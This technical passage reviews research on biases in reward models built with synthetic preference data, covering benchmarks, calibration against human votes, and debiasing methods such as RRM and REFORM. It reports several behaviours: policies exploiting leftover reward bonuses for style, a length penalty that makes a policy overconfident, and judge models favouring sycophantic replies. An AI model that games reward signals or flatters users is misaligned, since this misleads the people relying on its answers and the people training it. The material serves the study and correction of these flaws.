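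A developer can check whether the augmenting model leaves markers by training a small classifier to label replies as synthetic or original. The training and test replies should come from different prompts, so that the classifier can't rely on topics. With equal numbers of both kinds, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The BERT classifier that distinguished three students' replies suggests that accuracy will often be high.

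High classifier accuracy shows that synthetic replies contain markers, but not that those markers predict the label. To check that, the developer counts how often the classifier scores the chosen reply in a pair as the more synthetic one. This doesn't require knowing what the markers are. If the share is near 50%, the reward model should give the markers little or no bonus. A high share is ambiguous for fused replies, because the classifier may be relying partly on their better content.

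Pairing two replies with an unrelated prompt shows how much of a preference depends on the replies alone, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM*. For example, the good fusion about bread and the short reply A are equally useless as answers to a question about renewing a passport. If a trained reward model still scores the fusion 1.5 points higher under that prompt, most of the gap is probably a bonus for layout, length or wording. The test needs only one more scoring pass.

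Counting known markers is simpler still. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted traits in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference data, which several strong open reward models train on. When only one of the two replies was formatted as a list, that reply was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. If the replies differed in no other way, these rates would convert directly into reward bonuses of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

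Small imbalances take many pairs to detect. Distinguishing 54.4% from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 500 discordant pairs. The developer should also count synthetic pairs separately, since a large older dataset can hide an imbalance in a few thousand new pairs. A program can count bold type and lists at almost no expense, but detecting jargon requires a judge model. Both methods find only the markers the developer chose to check.

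### RM-Bench: the same error in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, use format rewriting to test finished reward models. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies, correct and incorrect. In the chat section, for example, the researchers had it insert factual errors into good answers. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown from each reply and summarised the result, so that each one exists in a concise, a detailed and a detailed Markdown version. Every chosen version meets every rejected version:

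| Chosen version | Against rejected concise | Against rejected detailed | Against rejected Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In a hard comparison, the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. If a reward model gives 1 point for correct content and a bonus of 1.1 for any list, it scores the correct reply higher when both replies are lists, but it scores a wrong list 0.1 points above correct prose.

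In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a correct sentence about quantum superposition scored 4.48 with one reward model. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

When the benchmark launched in October 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons. It scored 46.6% on the hard ones, so style outweighed the facts slightly more often than not. A 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model averaged 69.5%, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. Newer reward models may well do better.

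The style variants differ in content as well as style. In the chat section, the concise replies average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the detailed ones more than 350, so the concise replies must leave out a lot. Some could even omit the planted error. Still, a developer can build the same nine comparisons from existing pairs with four rewrites per pair, and can use the augmenting model itself instead of GPT-4o.

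### reWordBench: small changes that shouldn't matter

RM-Bench varies length and layout. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) introduced the RewardBench variant on which Crome lost almost 16 points. Its 28 changes include meaningless additions, such as "and true is true" repeated five times. Most changes apply equally to both replies, because a change such as adding quotation marks might fairly lower a reply's score but shouldn't affect which reply is better.

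One of the changes exposed a consistent formatting difference in RewardBench's maths pairs. The chosen reply always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected reply puts it under a Markdown heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. A developer who tests only on RewardBench could therefore take a preference for LaTeX as mathematical skill.

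Wu and colleagues also tried to remedy this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the scores of a text and its paraphrase together, much as a tie label does. The table compares this with ordinary training and with a data-augmentation baseline. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardBench, then on the transformed pairs.

| Category | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Similar scores for paraphrases |
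|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 93.0% / 80.8% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 67.5% / 54.6% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 79.8% / 72.6% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 85.2% / 67.0% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

The extra term reduced the accuracy drop from transformation in every category, and training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of changes. But accuracy on the unchanged pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the safety category, accuracy on the transformed pairs also fell, by 2.2 points, so the drop shrank there only because accuracy on the unchanged pairs fell more. A robustness score that measures only the drop can therefore improve because the reward model got worse at the original task.

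The tradeoff seems worthwhile in chat and reasoning if the reward model will have to score unusual text. When Wu and colleagues used the reward models for alignment, the more robust one led to better replies in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Skew and miscalibration

None of these tests shows whether people share the reward model's taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They computed two measures from the double-rewritten pairs described earlier, 100 per trait:

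- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the trait higher.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of three human voters pick different versions.

A 90% skew toward one version isn't a fault if people also prefer that version 90% of the time, but matching skews don't guarantee that the model and people agree on individual pairs. If, out of 100 pairs, the model prefers the longer reply in 50 and people prefer it in the other 50, both skews are 50%, but miscalibration is 100% because they disagree on every pair.

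The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork data. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five traits. Jargon was one of the worst cases. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree about 48% of the time, and the models disagreed with people more often than that. On average, the traits correlated at 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

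When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more sycophantic reply in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human labels with a judge model's may therefore introduce a bias toward sycophantic replies that the human labels didn't have.

The human judgments in this comparison are less reliable than the averages make them appear. Based on the published agreement rates, the three voters were unanimous on 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, fewer than the 22 or so expected if they had voted by coin toss. Many of the length majorities are therefore close to noise, and even an ideal reward model would have sizeable miscalibration on them. For vagueness, voters were unanimous on 56 of 98 pairs, but these voters were the researchers, because the questions needed expertise.

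### Training on rejected replies with an added bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither reply showed a given trait, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected reply to show it. The original chosen reply remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per trait, a tiny number compared with the Skywork data.

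Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. The improvement came mostly from two traits:

| Trait | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
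| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

For list structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The confidence interval includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance, but the method should produce such a rise because the reward models already liked lists about as much as people did. In the new pairs, the response with a list is always the rejected one, and training on them pushed the models' preference for lists about 10 points below people's. Sycophancy started below the human level and fell further.

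The developer should therefore measure how much people like a trait before correcting a reward model's preference for it. Training pairs that put the trait in the rejected reply work well when people dislike it, but if people like it, even only in some circumstances, those pairs remove a preference that the reward model ought to have.

(The structure results carry a further doubt. The instruction printed for turning structured replies back into plain ones is the instruction for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team used it, many of the "plain" versions may have kept their structure.)

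Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked nearly as well as training on each alone, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people.

### Do the new pairs teach dislike of GPT-4o?

In every rewritten pair, GPT-4o wrote the rejected reply and another source wrote the chosen one. Any marker of GPT-4o's wording therefore appears mostly in rejected replies, and q, the share of discordant pairs in which the marked reply was chosen, is close to zero. By the earlier derivation, training favours a reward model that penalises that wording along with the jargon or vagueness.

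The incentive to penalise GPT-4o's wording may be weak in practice. The rejected reply had already been judged worse before GPT-4o rewrote it, so a reward model that recognises the better content can rank many of these pairs correctly without any penalty. Training was also brief. But the experiment can't measure how large the penalty is. GPT-4o wrote both versions in all the test pairs, so any penalty on its wording would lower both scores and cancel out. The steady RewardBench average is only weak evidence against a penalty, since the benchmark wasn't designed to test for one model's style.

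For structure and jargon, the team added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena for every 750 rewritten ones, in proportion to how often the trait occurs, to keep the training data from drifting too far from natural text. These pairs let lists and jargon win sometimes, but they can do little to offset GPT-4o's markers. Suppose only one reply has such a marker in 50 of the 250 pairs, and the marked reply wins half of those. Counting the 750 rewritten pairs, the marked reply then wins 25 of 800, so q is 0.03 and the best-fitting bonus is still −3.4. The team added no ordinary pairs for length, vagueness or sycophancy.

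An easy, direct test would be for the developer to have GPT-4o rewrite a few hundred replies without adding any trait, then compare the rewrites' scores with the originals' before and after training. If the gap shifts against the rewrites, the reward model has learned to penalize GPT-4o's writing. The developer can fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen replies as well, with an instruction to leave the trait out. This adds one more rewrite per pair.

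### RRM: replies borrowed from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model), Crome's baseline, avoids the problem of authorship because it generates no text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues note that if 80% of chosen replies are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by picking the longer reply and ignoring the prompt. They therefore add pairs in which the better reply depends on the prompt.

Each prompt has its own chosen and rejected replies, plus four borrowed replies, two from each of two other prompts. A reply written for the prompt counts as better than any borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs. Any two borrowed replies count as tied, which gives six more. Half of the borrowed replies were chosen on their own prompts, so their bold type and stock phrases now also appear in losing replies.

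The team tested this by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen replies and none of the rejected ones, so q was 1 for that phrase. With all 14 extra pairs, q falls to 0.53 and the bonus to 0.14. That calculation ignores content, and pairs of on-topic and off-topic replies are so easy that they may correct the bonus very little. If only the ties count, q is 0.57 and the bonus 0.30. Either result is a large improvement on a bonus with no upper limit.

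To test the effect in practice, the researchers sampled 8 or 64 replies per prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and randomly added the phrase to 5% to 50% of them. The ordinary reward model picked replies with the phrase far too often. RRM picked them at a rate closer to the share of replies that had the phrase added.

On RewardBench, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from harder chat (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Policies trained with DPO on the two reward models' choices differed more:

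| Reward model | Average reply, characters | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate corrected for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1% | 33.5% | 7.27 |
| ODIN, which corrects only length | 1,559 | 37.1% | 48.3% | 8.39 |
| RRM | 1,723 | 43.3% | 52.5% | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 1,722 | 43.2% | 51.7% | 8.44 |

The length-corrected win rate rose by 19 points and the uncorrected one by only 2, so most of the benefit came from making replies shorter while keeping them about as appealing. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, achieved much of the same benefit. Including the ties made almost no difference to the policies, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher without them.

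RRM requires less generation but not less training. The 700,000 original pairs yield 9.8 million more. The team scored a random half of these with the ordinary reward model and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2, which brought the total to 2.4 million. The ordinary model trained on 700,000 pairs, so some of RRM's advantage may come from the extra training.

RRM's labels are also based on the assumption that even a rejected reply is acceptable for its own prompt, which is false for harmful requests. If the rejected reply explains how to build a weapon, RRM labels it as better than a borrowed reply about bread, or even a borrowed refusal that happens to fit. This may partly explain why RRM lowered safety accuracy in the separate replication mentioned earlier. Developers could leave harmful prompts out of the borrowing step with little effort.

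For rewritten or fused replies, borrowing should balance the augmenting model's markers without anyone having to identify them. It can't correct a wrong label on the original pair or help determine whether a fused reply is better than its source.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that if a developer removes the bonus for length, policy training will push harder on other traits that are still rewarded, especially those that tend to accompany length.

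They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. There were three settings, with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points, and four runs of each. From no penalty to the highest:

- The average reply shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended.
- The policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
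- The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy showed no significant change.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that it did so by redirecting the policy towards confidence, as the paper proposes. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" take up tokens, so a penalty on tokens removes them directly, even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's scores. Earlier tests did find that reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt, which supports the paper's account. Both mechanisms could be at work, and either would make the policy overconfident.

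The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can rule this out. In the proof, four starting policies are trained against the same corrected reward model, so the test scores are identical each time. The correction works cleanly for one policy, works but shifts another trait for a second, and makes the other two worse. The earlier results on bold type suggest how this could happen. A policy that already uses bold often can exploit a leftover bonus straight away, while one that almost never uses it gives the reward model little to reward at first.

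The proof covers both RewardBench and RM-Bench. It shows that a good score on such benchmarks can't guarantee a good policy, but not that they usually mislead. A test of a published length correction suggests that the gap matters in practice. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction to five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across all replies fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original correlation with length. With one model, best-of-N accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points.

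Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend running best-of-N or a short round of policy training from at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. These tests take far more compute than a benchmark run and cover only the tracked traits, so a developer who adds synthetic replies should also track the augmenting model's own markers.

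### Searching for replies that the reward model gets wrong

The methods above need a list of traits or a supply of other prompts. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to find its own weak points by looking for good replies that it scores low and bad replies that it scores high.

The method builds a good reply with a low score token by token. A policy trained on the preference data proposes the most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that lowers the reward most while keeping the text fluent. For bad replies, it uses a policy trained on reversed labels and searches for a high reward instead. It keeps a new good reply only if the reward model scores it below the original bad reply, and a new bad reply only if it scores above the original good one. It then adds the pair to the training data with the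 correct label.

Pathmanathan and Huang start from the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss because they believe these influence the reward model most. MARS does the opposite, augmenting the pairs with the smallest score gaps. An advantage of Pathmanathan and Huang's choice is that confidently ranked pairs are probably mislabelled less often.

REFORM enlarged the data by only 10% on each of two safety datasets, while the researchers' version of RRM enlarged it eightfold. Ten percent is exactly two new replies for every selected pair, so either all of them passed the filter or the published totals weren't adjusted for it. The researchers then altered the test replies by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of RRM or ordinary training, although capitals were a slight exception.

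Accuracy on undisturbed pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other dataset. These drops amount to three and nine pairs out of 512. Policies trained with PPO and DPO on the new reward model were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful according to Gemini. Changes in their diversity were small and mixed.

Generation is slow because the reward model has to score every candidate token. With 10 candidates at each step, a 200-token reply takes 2,000 scorings, though the method needs no large outside model. The labels are only right if the two policies behave as intended. Each policy also writes for only one side of the pairs, so its wording could become another marker of which side a reply belongs to. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new replies, and they don't claim the result is robust to every kind of rewording.

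The same search could be useful after training on fused replies. It would start from bad advice about bread and look for the phrasing and layout that get the highest score without improving the advice. A developer would learn which markers raise the score without having to list them first.

### Simpler measures

Developers can also change how they build the pairs. No published work seems to test the measures below on reward models trained with rewritten or fused replies, so the argument for them relies mostly on the marker derivation.

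| Measure | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both replies | Twice as many rewrites | Preferences the underlying language model already had |
| Rewrite one reply, chosen at random | None beyond the rewrite itself | Changes in quality caused by the rewriting |
| Use several augmenting models | Access to each model and separate checks | Markers the models share, and any link between source and label |
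| Cap the synthetic share | Fewer new pairs | Markers that the older data can't offset |
| Collect fresh human labels | About $3 per pair for three votes | People's own taste for length or layout |

Rewriting both replies in every pair puts the marker in both, so the data can neither create a bonus for the marker nor rule one out. Rewriting one reply per pair, with a coin toss to decide whether it is the chosen or the rejected one, teaches the reward model to ignore the marker. Many pairs then have the marker in only one reply, and that reply is the chosen one about half the time, so the best-fitting bonus is about zero. With 1,000 pairs, chance could still produce a bonus or penalty of up to about 0.12, but strictly alternating between chosen and rejected replies removes it. For format rewriting with inherited labels, rewriting one reply per pair is probably the best measure available, and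 it adds no expense.

The coin toss doesn't work for fusion, because a rejected reply that has been fused with better ones may no longer be the worse reply in its pair. To balance those pairs, the developer needs others in which the fused reply is worse than an ordinary one, such as a fusion of two weak replies paired with the best original. Someone has to check that the fused reply is in fact worse.

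If three augmenting models each write a third of the fused replies and the fused reply always wins, q is still 1 for all three sets of markers. Each bonus may grow more slowly, because each marker appears in fewer pairs. The benefits of using several models are that they make different mistakes and that the developer can pair one model's fusion with another's. *Artificial Hivemind* documented similarities between language models, which limit how much variety this adds.

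A cap on the synthetic share works only if the original data contain the marker. Suppose that in 2,000 of 60,000 original pairs, only one reply has the marker, and that reply wins half the time. Adding 6,000 synthetic pairs in which the marked reply always wins gives the marker a bonus of 1.95, while adding 600 gives it a bonus of 0.47. If the original data contain no such pairs, the marked reply wins every time (q = 1) with either addition, as it did in the experiment with planted biases. RMBoost's pilot study also supports some cap, but its reasons may be unrelated to markers.

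Of these measures, only fresh human labels can show whether the marked replies are better. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per vote, or $3 for a pair with three votes, before the recruitment platform's fees. At that rate, labelling 500 discordant pairs would cost $1,500 and give the marked reply's win rate to within about 4 percentage points. Relabelling 150,000 pairs would cost $450,000, so most developers will have to use human labels to audit the synthetic ones rather than replace them.

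Annotators' votes reflect layout as well as content. To get votes on content alone, a developer can remove the Markdown from both replies before showing them. The developer can also collect votes on a second, smaller set with the formatting left in to find out whether it helps.
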